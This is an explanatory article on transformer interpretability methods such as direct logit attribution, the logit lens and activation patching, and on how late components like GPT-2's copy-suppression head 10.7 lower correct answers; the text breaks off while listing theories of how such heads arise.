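# Do late transformer layers suppress correct answers, and how can suppression be told from amplification?

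## How a transformer's answer is summed from its components

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It produces text by scoring every possible next word or piece of a word. Each score is a sum of contributions from many separate parts of the network, so researchers can examine how much each part raised or lowered it. Some researchers report that parts near the end of the network lower the correct answer's score, leaving a wrong answer with the highest score.

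The correct continuation of the prompt "The number of p's in apple is" is 2. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) report in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that some open models mostly print 1 on prompts of this form, even though a classifier can recover the right count from the numbers inside the model. A late part of the network may have lowered the score of 2 or raised the score of 1, and the printed answer would look the same either way. To tell which happened, one has to trace both scores back to the components that produced them.

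### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has 50,257 of them. An embedding matrix turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every later part of the network adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this description standard. In that paper's account, the residual stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added.

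Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) each add a vector to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares the vector at the current position with the vectors up to that point, turns the comparison into a set of weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted, linearly transformed mix of those vectors to the current stream. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds. A layer has several heads side by side and then one MLP. Most software joins the heads' results before a single large multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results. Each head can therefore be treated as its own term in the sum, so "component" here means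 one attention head or one MLP.

The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position. It normalises the final vector there and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number called its logit. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

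Adding the same amount to all logits leaves every probability unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the others. Two relative measures are common. A token's centred logit is its logit minus the mean logit over the vocabulary. The logit difference is the correct token's logit minus the logit of a named rival, or minus the mean of several rivals' logits; Datta and colleagues use the two most probable wrong tokens. Logit differences are measured in nats, units based on the natural logarithm, so a difference of 1 means the correct token is about 2.7 times as probable as its rival. Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda recommend the logit difference in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). A component that raises both tokens' logits equally doesn't change it, and it can reveal partial changes that don't affect the tokens' ranking, and hence the accuracy.

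### Direct logit attribution

Let x be the final residual vector at the last position, e the embedding of the last token, and c_1 to c_n the outputs of all the components at that position. Then

x = e + c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n

If the model multiplied x by W_U with nothing in between, each logit would split at once into one term per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the decomposition in this bare form. Actual models normalise first. Under RMSNorm, the version in the Llama models, the network divides x by s, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain g. With ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication and W_U[t] for the unembedding vector of token t, this gives

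logit(t) = W_U[t] · (g ⊙ x) / s

GPT-2 uses the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries before scaling, takes the standard deviation as s, and adds a learned bias at the end. As Elhage and colleagues note, subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, so one can apply it to each component's output separately. The bias is a constant that belongs to no component. The scale s complicates the sum because it depends on x, and therefore on every component at once.

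Direct logit attribution (DLA) gets round this by freezing s at the value it had in the full run. Component i then gives token t the amount

DLA_i(t) = W_U[t] · (g ⊙ c_i) / s

and these amounts, together with the embedding's share and any bias term, add up to the token's logit. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) applies the same frozen-scale formula to whole attention and MLP layers. The split can also go finer: *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) breaks an MLP's share down to single neurons and a head's share down by the prompt tokens it came from. On the apple prompt, that would separate what a head carries over from the letter "p" from what it carries over from the word.

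Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models a dozen labelled sentences and a new one to label. They then summed each component's contribution to the logit difference between the two labels and compared the total with the model's actual output. The mean error was 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer open model, and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. In Qwen, the correct label led by 0.68 nats on average. Attention heads in the last six layers contributed +0.66, heads in layers 21 to 29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. Some components can therefore reduce the correct label's lead even when the model favours that label.

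### A worked example

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream, RMSNorm with a gain of 1 in both dimensions, an embedding of zero, and a vocabulary of two tokens, 1 and 2. The unembedding vector is (2, 1) for token 1 and (1, 3) for token 2, the correct answer. Three components add their outputs to the residual stream at the last position.

| Component | Output | Amount for token 2 | Amount for token 1 | Logit difference (2 minus 1) |
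|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | (1, 3) | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Middle MLP | (2, 1) | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Late MLP | (4, −3) | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The outputs sum to (7, 1). The mean of the squares is (49 + 1) / 2 = 25, so s is 5. The late MLP's amount for token 2 is (1 × 4 + 3 × −3) / 5 = −1, and the other entries are calculated the same way. Applying the same calculation to the summed vector gives (7 + 3) / 5 = 2 for token 2 and (14 + 1) / 5 = 3 for token 1, which matches the column sums. The model prints 1, with a probability of about 73 per cent.

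Only the late MLP contributes a negative amount to the correct token. Without its row, and with s still at 5, token 2 wins by 3 to 2. Half of the −2 in its last column comes from lowering token 2's logit and half from raising token 1's, but the logit difference doesn't show this split.

Actually removing the late MLP's output would also change s. The remaining vector is (3, 4), with a root mean square of about 3.54, so the logits become 4.24 for token 2 and 2.83 for token 1. The late MLP's true effect on token 2's logit is therefore 2 − 4.24 = −2.24, more than twice the −1 calculated by DLA.

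In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in GPT-2 Small. On 1,000 text sequences, they compared each attention head's DLA with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and recomputed the normalisation. The average error was 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect, so a head with a small score may well have a true effect of the opposite sign. They also fine-tuned a version of the model in which a constant replaces the varying scale. Its error was exactly zero, so the frozen scale accounts for all of the error in the original model.

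Their figure is for a single token's logit, and DLA can be more accurate for the logit difference. In the example, DLA gives −2 for the difference, and the true value is −2.41. The error is smaller for the difference because the change of scale multiplies what remains after the removal, which is 1 for the difference and 3 for the logit.

### Four other measurements

The logit lens applies a model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT* and found that GPT-2's intermediate predictions move gradually towards the final one, often getting close well before the last layer. The method works because each layer adds to the same vector, so there is little benefit to changing coordinates between layers. But it shows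 only what already looks like a next-token prediction. In one of nostalgebraist's tests, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text. The word stayed far down the ranking until the last few layers, although the network must have carried some trace of it to copy it.

Ablation measures what changes when a component's normal output is missing. The researcher replaces that output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt, then runs the rest of the network. Gao and Gao used averages to replace the outputs of twenty heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B that copy labels from matching examples ("readers"), and the correct label's lead fell by 0.74 nats. Doing the same to twenty random heads from the same layers changed the lead by 0.02 nats. The result depends a good deal on the choice of replacement, though. In another test, they kept a set of named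 heads and replaced all the others. The named set did no better than a random set when the replacements were averages from ordinary text, but the two sets performed differently when the averages came from matching prompts.

With activation patching, one looks for the place in the network that carries the difference between two prompts. Datta and colleagues pair "The number of a's in apple is" with "The number of a's in ada is", run both, and copy one internal activation from the first (clean) run into the second (corrupted) one. Their score is

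(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit difference for the clean prompt's answer. A score of 1 means that the single copied activation restores the clean result completely, and 0 means that it does nothing. Below 0, the copy pushes the output further from the clean answer.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states, such as the residual stream at one layer, to test whether they contain a piece of information. Datta and colleagues train a linear probe for each layer to predict how often a letter occurs in a word, and test it on words left out of its training. High accuracy shows that the count is recoverable at that layer, but testing whether later components use it requires an intervention such as patching.

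### Direct and indirect effects

A component can affect the answer directly and indirectly. Its direct effect comes from the part of its output that stays in the residual stream and passes straight through the final normalisation and unembedding. DLA measures only this effect. Its indirect effect comes through later heads and MLPs, which take its output as input and produce different outputs as a result. Ablation and activation patching capture both effects together, provided the later components are recomputed after the change. The last layer's MLP has only a direct effect, because only the normalisation and unembedding follow it. The earlier a component is, the more later components its output can affect.

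*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes how later components can change a head's effect on the answer in ways the head's direct score misses. A later head may amplify or cancel the part of an earlier head's output that favours the answer, and after a cancellation the direct score can even have the wrong sign. The direct score also misses any output that favours the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it.

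Gao and Gao measured the two routes for the twenty readers in Qwen3-4B. They took a prompt, replaced one example sentence with one from the opposite class, and patched the readers' outputs from the changed prompt into the original. The correct label's lead fell by 1.08 nats. When they also held the inputs of all attention heads in the last six layers at their original values, it fell by only 0.81. Holding the inputs of the MLPs in those layers as well reduced the fall to 0.39. Gao and Gao count that remaining third or so as going straight to the logits, although the layers between the readers and the last six could still respond. In Llama-3.2-3B the same procedure did not reduce the fall, which was 0.86 nats at first and 1.09 with both sets of inputs held. A direct score for heads with the same job would thus capture about a third of their effect in Qwen3-4B and essentially all of it in Llama-3.2-3B.

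## How to tell a lowered answer from a raised rival

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In the two-token example above, the late MLP lowered the correct token's logit by 1 and raised the wrong token's by 1, which looks like half suppression and half amplification. The probabilities would have been the same if the MLP had only lowered the correct token's logit by 2, or only raised the wrong token's by 2.

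The same problem occurs with a larger vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose one component subtracts 1 from the correct token's logit, and another adds 1 to the logit of each of the other 50,256 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Both change the output probabilities in the same way, but the correct token's raw DLA score is −1 for the first component and 0 for the second.

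Some well-known work has relied on the raw sign all the same. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, split each MLP's output into the vectors that its single neurons add. They counted a neuron as raising a token's probability when its vector gave that token a positive score, and as lowering it when the score was negative. The exact condition is different. If a component adds a_t to the logit of each token t, the new probability is

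p′(t) = p(t) · exp(a_t) / Σ_v p(v) · exp(a_v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token gains only if its exp(a_t) is larger than the average of exp(a_v), weighted by the current probabilities. With a positive score it can still lose, because likely competitors may have larger ones.

In a 24-layer GPT-2, Geva and colleagues looked for the MLP updates that dropped the leading token furthest down the ranking. The ten neurons with the largest outputs gave the falling token an average score of +0.1. In updates that lifted the model's eventual answer to first place, the answer's mean score was 1.3, but the minimum was −4.9. An update can therefore promote a token overall even if it contains a strongly negative score for that token. Geva and colleagues' conclusion that MLPs build predictions mainly by promoting tokens may well be right, but the signs of the scores alone can't establish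 it.

### Three components that lower the correct answer's probability

A contribution must be measured against a reference point, usually the vocabulary mean or a named rival. A third option is a bystander, a token that is neither the correct answer nor the rival. Suppose the logits are 2.5 for the correct answer, 2 for the rival and 0 for the bystander. Component A subtracts 1 from the correct answer's logit, component B adds 1 to the rival's, and component C halves all three logits. The probability gap in the table is the rival's probability minus the correct answer's.

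| | Logits (rival, correct, bystander) | Probabilities | Correct minus rival | Probability gap | Correct minus bystander | Rival minus bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 2.5, 0 | 0.359, 0.592, 0.049 | 0.5 | −0.233 | 2.5 | 2 |
| A | 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.574, 0.348, 0.078 | −0.5 | 0.226 | 1.5 | 2 |
| B | 3, 2.5, 0 | 0.604, 0.366, 0.030 | −0.5 | 0.238 | 2.5 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1.25, 0 | 0.377, 0.484, 0.139 | 0.25 | −0.107 | 1.25 | 1 |

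The logit difference between the correct token and its rival is the same for A and B, and the probability gap is almost the same, but comparing each token with the bystander distinguishes the two cases. Under A, the correct token's lead over the bystander falls from 2.5 to 1.5. Under B, that lead stays at 2.5, and the rival's lead over the bystander grows from 2 to 3. If we add 1 to all of A's logits, which changes no probability, the logits for the rival, correct token and bystander are 3, 2.5 and 1 under A and 3, 2.5 and 0 under B, so the cases differ only in the bystander's logit.

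Component C flattens the distribution, but it is easy to mistake for a suppressor. It lowers the correct token's probability by about 11 percentage points and cuts its lead over the bystander by 1.25, which is more than A does. However, it halves the rival's lead over the bystander as well, and the correct token stays on top. Flattening lowers the leading token most. It can't put a wrong answer first by itself, but it can shrink the correct token's lead enough for another component to overturn it easily.

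The vocabulary mean works poorly in this example because each token makes up a third of it. B leaves the correct token's logit unchanged, yet lowers its centred logit from 1 to 0.67. In GPT-2's vocabulary, adding 1 to a single rival's logit would raise the mean by only 1/50,257, so the centred logit would separate A from B well enough. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the centred logit to measure the net effect of patching, and reports each effect as a percentage change. Percentages help identify flattening, because C shrinks the centred logits of all three tokens by the same 50 per cent.

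Even in a large vocabulary, the mean has the weakness of giving every token equal weight. A component that adds 1 to the logits of 25,000 tokens the model would never print here lowers the correct token's centred logit by about 0.5 while hardly changing the probabilities. Comparing the answer with bystanders of the same kind, such as 3 and 4 for the apple prompt, avoids this. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) takes a similar approach to multiple-choice questions, comparing the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the mean over all four options. The paper's reason is that some components support the correct option by lowering the others. Several bystanders are safer than one, since a component may raise or lower any single token for unrelated reasons. Including a few common words also helps, because a component that raises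 every digit equally would go undetected if all the bystanders were digits.

### What the logit difference and the probability gap leave out

Datta and colleagues compare the correct count's logit with the mean logit of two wrong counts. Adding 1 to one wrong count's logit lowers the difference by 0.5, and so does subtracting 0.5 from the correct count's logit, so the difference can't show which logit changed. To quantify suppression, they use the probability gap because, they say, it captures both a rise in the wrong answer and a fall in the right one. It does capture both, so it can't show that a component suppressed anything.

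Flattening causes a different error in activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch that merely damages the model, making its output more uniform, improves the logit difference whenever the corrupted run favours the wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 in the clean run and trails by 2 in the corrupted run. A patch that carries no information about the answer but halves every logit cuts the deficit to 1, giving a restoration score of (−1 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.25. A patch that doubles every logit scores −0.5 and looks like a suppressor. Checking the individual logits, as they advise, reveals both errors.

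A probability also can't fall below zero, so a change in probability can understate suppression when the right answer is already unlikely. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head), that reduce the model's preference for the right name. Zhang and Nanda patched each head's output into a corrupted prompt in which the names had swapped roles. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. "Mary" had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Detection required a drop of 0.027, and head 11.10 went undetected because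 it lowered the probability by only 0.022. When they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detected. Using the logit difference, they detected both heads in each test.

The size of a probability change also depends on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. If one layer raises the probability by 9 points and another by 4, the first doesn't necessarily change the logit more. Probabilities are still useful alongside logits, and *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports both. The logits show which components push an answer below the average, while the probabilities help separate changes in particular answers from a shift across the whole vocabulary.

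### Removing the last MLP

The first step in a test for suppression, then, is to record a component's centred contributions to the correct token, the rival and several bystanders. The next is to remove the component and see whether the logits move as those contributions predict. The last MLP is the best place to do it. Write m for the residual vector just before that MLP. The model's logits are

W_U · norm(m + MLP(m))

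and a logit-lens reading at m gives

W_U · norm(m)

Setting the MLP's output to zero gives exactly the second expression. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, state more generally that a lens reading at any depth is the model's output with all later layers' contributions set to zero. Comparing the lens reading just before the last MLP with the final logits therefore measures the exact effect of ablating that MLP. When an earlier component is removed, later ones sometimes change their output and partly compensate (self-repair), but no later component can adjust to the removal of the last MLP.

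The effect of the last layer's attention heads is harder to measure, because the final MLP takes their output as input and may strengthen or cancel it. A lens reading taken just before the heads leaves out both the heads and the MLP, so the change from that reading to the one at m shows only the effect the heads would have in a network with no final MLP.

Ablation also changes the scale s, which DLA holds fixed. Let s₀ be the scale without component i. For a model with RMSNorm, the true direct effect on token t is

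DLA_i(t) + W_U[t] · (g ⊙ (x − c_i)) · (1/s − 1/s₀)

DLA measures what the component wrote for the token. The added term measures the effect of rescaling what the rest of the network wrote, by the same factor for every token. In the two-token example, s₀ is 3.54 and s is 5. The correct token's logit falls by 1 through what the MLP wrote and by a further 1.24 through rescaling, so more than half of its fall is flattening. The wrong token's logit rises by 1 through what the MLP wrote and falls by 0.83 through rescaling.

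A component can flatten the distribution even if its DLA score is zero for every token. If an MLP writes a long vector that favours no token, and this doubles s, every logit halves, as under component C. This effect shows up only when the scale is recomputed. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* measures a component's direct effect by swapping its output in the residual stream before the final normalisation. The normalisation then runs on the altered vector, so the measurements include the change in scale.

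Zero is a questionable replacement, though. Belrose and colleagues point out that a layer's average output may be far from zero, and that the network may have come to rely on that average as a constant. Mean ablation substitutes the average, so it removes only what is particular to the prompt. The two methods can give sharply different results, so it is worth running both. If the last MLP raised the token 1 by the same amount on every counting prompt, zero ablation would show this increase, but mean ablation over counting prompts would show no effect.

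A third option is to patch in the MLP's output from a matched prompt with a different correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer matched prompts to ablation in most situations, partly because the activations stay closer to those the model normally produces. The swap also shows whether the MLP's push follows the correct answer or stays on one token. A separate test, using prompts with different starting leads, can show whether a push towards the rival is constant or grows with the rival's existing lead.

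### Readings from earlier layers

The logit lens skips more of the network when applied at earlier layers, and it becomes less reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes its output as highly informative in the final third of a network and often gibberish in the early layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers of the open models BLOOM and OPT-125M.

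Belrose and colleagues trace the logit lens's errors to the missing average output of the later layers and to what they call representational drift. Different layers may encode the same feature in different ways, while the unembedding matrix fits only the last layer's encoding. Drift can also look like suppression. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically gave some tokens more probability than the model's final output did. This bias, measured as the divergence between the average lens distribution and the average final one, was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits. If the lens overrates the correct token at layer 20, the token's later fall may only reflect a decrease in this bias.

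Their remedy, the tuned lens, adjusts the residual vector h at each layer before the usual reading:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

The matrix A converts the layer's encoding of features into the last layer's, and the vector b replaces the missing average output. Belrose and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained A and b separately for each layer to match the final output distribution. The resulting predictions were much less biased than the plain lens's and more accurate in every model the team tested.

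A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, which is a drawback when studying suppression. If the last layers regularly shift probability from one token to another, the lens can build that shift into its earlier readings, and the layers that cause it will appear to have little effect. Training the lens on general text limits this risk when the shift occurs only on an unusual task, such as counting letters. A fall that appears under both the plain and the tuned lens is better evidence than a fall under either one. Sometimes the choice of lens hardly matters. When *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the plain lens with tuned ones on 100 yes-or-no questions, its results did not change significantly, although the check used only one training run.

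### Which prompts, and compared with what

Datta and colleagues average their lens readings over prompts that the model answered wrongly. The final gap between the printed answer and the correct one is positive on every such prompt, because otherwise the model would have printed the correct one. The gap need not be positive at earlier layers, so selecting these prompts biases the average towards a late rise in the gap. Correctly answered prompts can't serve as a control for this measure, since the printed answer is then the correct one and the gap is zero at every layer.

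Centred contributions to fixed tokens don't have this limitation. For example, we can compare the last MLP's contribution to the token 1 on prompts where 1 is right with its contribution on prompts where 1 is wrong. If the two are equal and positive, the MLP pushes towards 1 whatever the question, and helps only when 1 is correct.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. It measures how the last MLP in GPT-2 Small changes the probability of the actual next token at 204,800 positions in Wikipedia text. Balogh sorted the positions by how many of seven chosen neurons were active, an indicator of how predictable the context is. With none active, the MLP raised the next token's probability by 0.187 on average. With all seven active, the MLP lowered that probability by 0.020 on average. The least predictable group contained only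 206 positions and the most predictable 77,950, so the average over all positions works out to about −0.01. But even in the most predictable group, where the average probability fell, the MLP moved the actual next token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times, so the model made more correct top guesses. The negative average is therefore not enough to call the MLP a suppressor.

The test also needs a comparison with other components, because a large model has so many that some will score low by chance. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) scored all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on the "John and Mary" task and found that about 900 had a negligible effect. Even if the scores were normally distributed noise, about 23 heads would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. The signs are trustworthy only for the larger effects. Among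 heads that clearly mattered, the paper's attribution method agreed with activation patching on every sign, and the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.905. Over all heads, the correlation was 0.39.

A fair comparison set consists of components from the same layers with outputs of similar length. Length matters because almost any neuron with a large output would look remarkable next to randomly chosen ones. In the updates that Geva and colleagues found lifted the eventual answer to first place, that token's scores ranged from −0.2 to 0.2 for randomly chosen neurons and from −4.9 to 8.5 for the neurons with the largest outputs. It is also safer to pick the suspected suppressors on one half of the prompts and measure them on the other.

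### How attribution methods lose negative heads

Ranking components by how much they support an answer can hide those that suppress it. Layer-wise Target Propagation, a method from Jantsch and colleagues, starts from the unembedding vector of one target token and carries it backwards through the network with the activations frozen. It scores each component's direct and indirect contribution to the target's logit, using one forward and one backward pass. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that the method structurally misses suppressive mechanisms, such as the negative heads in the "John and Mary" task, because it stops before the softmax.

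The explanation fits components that lower a rival's logit, which raises the target's probability without adding to the target's logit, so a score based on the target's logit misses them. Heads that lower the target's own logit should be different, because a signed logit score can detect them. Jantsch and colleagues' perfect agreement on signs suggests that their method often does. But a researcher who keeps only the top-ranked components excludes these heads. When Jantsch and colleagues restored components in order of rank, a tiny fraction of them brought the target's probability to more than 140 per cent of its normal value. The probability then fell as opposing components were restored.

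Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem in circuit research, which aims to find the set of components responsible for a behaviour. A researcher who finds half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may seem to have recovered the model's full performance. One proposed safeguard is to compare the whole output distribution with the original using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure treats any difference as an error, whether it helps the correct answer or hurts it, but it also includes much variation unrelated to the task.

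## Negative attention heads in GPT-2

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 Small, which Zhang and Nanda used to compare patching metrics, are probably the best-documented suppressors in any language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found them while studying how the model completes the same kind of sentence, in which the first half names Mary and John and the second has John giving something away. The task, indirect object identification, is to predict the name that appears only once. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, preferred the correct name to the repeated one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

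Wang and colleagues looked for heads that directly affect this preference. For each head, they replaced its output at the last position with its output on a matching sentence about three unrelated people. The change could reach the logits through the residual stream and the later MLPs, but not through other attention heads. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the correct name's lead. Replacing the output of head 10.7 or 11.10 increased the lead, so these two heads normally reduce it.

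A head could do that by lowering "Mary" or by raising "John". All five heads attend strongly to "Mary" from the last position, but 10.7 and 11.10 write in the opposite direction to the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. For 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, so they called these heads name movers. When they reversed the sign of the output for the other two, the negative name movers, the name reached the top five 98 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for an average head. Without the reversal, the name is therefore nearly always among the five tokens in the whole vocabulary that these heads lower most. Such a token lies well below the vocabulary mean, so these heads suppress the correct answer.

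The negative name movers would have been easy to overlook, because a comparison of overall performance would have favoured a circuit without these suppressors. The full circuit of 26 heads, which includes them, fell 0.46 short of the model's logit difference, while a simpler circuit without the negative heads and several others came within 0.1 of it.

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the loss when its answer is wrong. Their task couldn't test this, because the name whose logit the heads lower is always the right one.

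### What head 10.7 does on ordinary text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, and concluded that its main role is to lower the logits of tokens that the model is about to repeat. In their example, "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to the first "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". McDougall, Conmy and Rushing (2023) report in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that without the head, the model continues "love and love".

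The head can make "war" more likely without raising its logit, by lowering the logit of "love". Suppose the model would otherwise give "love" a probability of 0.5, "war" 0.3 and all other tokens combined 0.2. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1, the probability of "love" falls to 0.27 and that of "war" rises to 0.44.

The same three steps account for the head's behaviour on the Mary and John sentences. The name movers predict "Mary", which already occurs in the prompt, and the negative heads attend to it and lower it. To check the link, McDougall and colleagues changed only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers, using values from sentences with unrelated names. The negative heads then attended to both names about equally. The remaining difference in attention was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. (This dependence also makes the two heads responsible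 for 39 per cent of the self-repair that follows removal of the name movers.)

Copy suppression also explains anti-induction heads. After the sequence A B … A, an induction head raises the prediction of B, while an anti-induction head attends to the same earlier B and lowers it. On repeated sequences of random tokens, head 10.7 had the strongest anti-induction score of any head in GPT-2 Small. It also had the highest copy-suppression score on the Mary and John task. Random tokens have no names or grammar, so the head's behaviour can't be specific to the Mary and John task.

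### How strong the evidence is

McDougall and colleagues tested the last step, in which the head lowers the token's logit, directly on the model's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the logits that head 10.7 would add if it attended to that token alone, which gives a column of 50,257 numbers. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten most negative entries in its own column, and for 98.86 per cent it was in the lowest 5 per cent. Adding a constant to every entry in a column does not change the ranks, so this test avoids the problem with raw signs.

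The exceptions were largely function words such as "of", "the" and "their". The weights also predicted the head's behaviour on real text. In 78.24 per cent of cases where the head gave a token more than 10 per cent of its attention, that token was among the ten it lowered most. Often the head lowered a closely related token even more. After "prisons", for example, it may lower "prison" more than "prisons".

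For the attention step, they used a token's unembedding vector as the head's query, to represent a prediction of that token, and compared it with a key for every token in the vocabulary. The token's own key was the best match for 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary. But because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, a head that merely matched the current word with earlier copies of itself might also score well. They therefore repeated the test with the model's internal representation of the current word as the query, and the match was much weaker.

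On real text, though, the query contains more than a predicted token's unembedding vector. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only that direction, they recovered 25 per cent of the head's effect. They raised this to 61 per cent by including related words and fitting a scale and an offset for each token. *All's Fair in Love and Love* describes the poor understanding of the query as the project's main limitation.

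McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's effect comes from copy suppression by ablating everything else it does. The ablation keeps the head's output from an earlier token only if that token is among the 5 per cent of tokens in the context that the model currently predicts most strongly, as read by the logit lens. Of that output, it keeps only the part that lowers the prediction of that same token, and it replaces everything else with averages. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones, and compared it with the divergence from removing the head's direct effect altogether. The restricted head preserved 76.9 per cent of the effect overall, and 88.1 per cent in the 1 per cent of completions where the head mattered most.

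When McDougall and colleagues applied the same restriction to other heads in the last three layers, many kept more than half of their effect, although none matched head 10.7. The 76.9 per cent for head 10.7 should therefore be compared with a baseline well above zero. The figure also depends on the measure, and falls to 45 per cent when the effect is measured by the absolute change in loss.

They also examined a sample of individual completions, drawn from the 5 per cent where removing the head did the most damage. That 5 per cent accounts for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80 per cent of the sample, the same token from the context was among the model's top ten predictions, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose scores it lowered most. For example, in "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords", the head lowers the score for a second "Adobe"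 just before "passwords". The sample contains only cases in which the head helps, so the 80 per cent doesn't describe its average behaviour.

### Why the head lowers the average loss

Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. In the "love" example, the head reduces the loss by 0.38 if the next word is anything except "love", such as "war", and increases it by 0.62 if the next word is "love". The head therefore reduces the average loss if "love" is right in fewer than 38 per cent of such contexts.

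More generally, suppose that the model gives a token probability q in some kind of context, and that the token is correct there with frequency r. Lowering its logit by a small amount δ changes the expected loss by about

δ (r − q)

which is negative whenever the model gives the token more probability than its frequency warrants. In the Mary and John sentences, the name that the head lowers is correct every time. There r is 1, and lowering the name can only do harm. Ordinary text contains enough mistaken repetitions for the head to reduce the loss overall.

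However, the benefit holds only on average. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 increased the loss almost as often as it reduced it. Most of the heads in the last three layers had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 were harmful on most completions, yet beneficial on average. So a late component that suppresses the correct answer in a set of the model's mistakes may still be useful elsewhere.

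Head 10.7 also makes the model less certain. McDougall and colleagues subtracted each head's output from the final logits and recalculated the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Most heads reduce entropy, but 10.7 increases it more than any other head. A head that flattened the whole distribution would also increase entropy, but the test on the weights shows that 10.7 acts specifically on the tokens it attends to.

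They then measured overconfidence by comparing the model's stated probabilities with how often its predictions came true. Their score is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for a model that is always certain and overconfident to the greatest possible degree. Again head 10.7 stood out, lowering the score where most heads raise it. (The accompanying text has the model becoming underconfident once the head is gone. That contradicts the measurement and is probably a slip.)

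### Three theories of how such heads arise

A head that now improves calibration may have formed for a different reason. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why such heads form, which they call speculative.

According to the overconfidence theory, training might produce heads that reduce the model's confidence in predictions it is already nearly certain of. This is because once a token's probability is close to 1, raising its logit further hardly reduces the loss when the token is right, but keeps increasing the loss when it is wrong.

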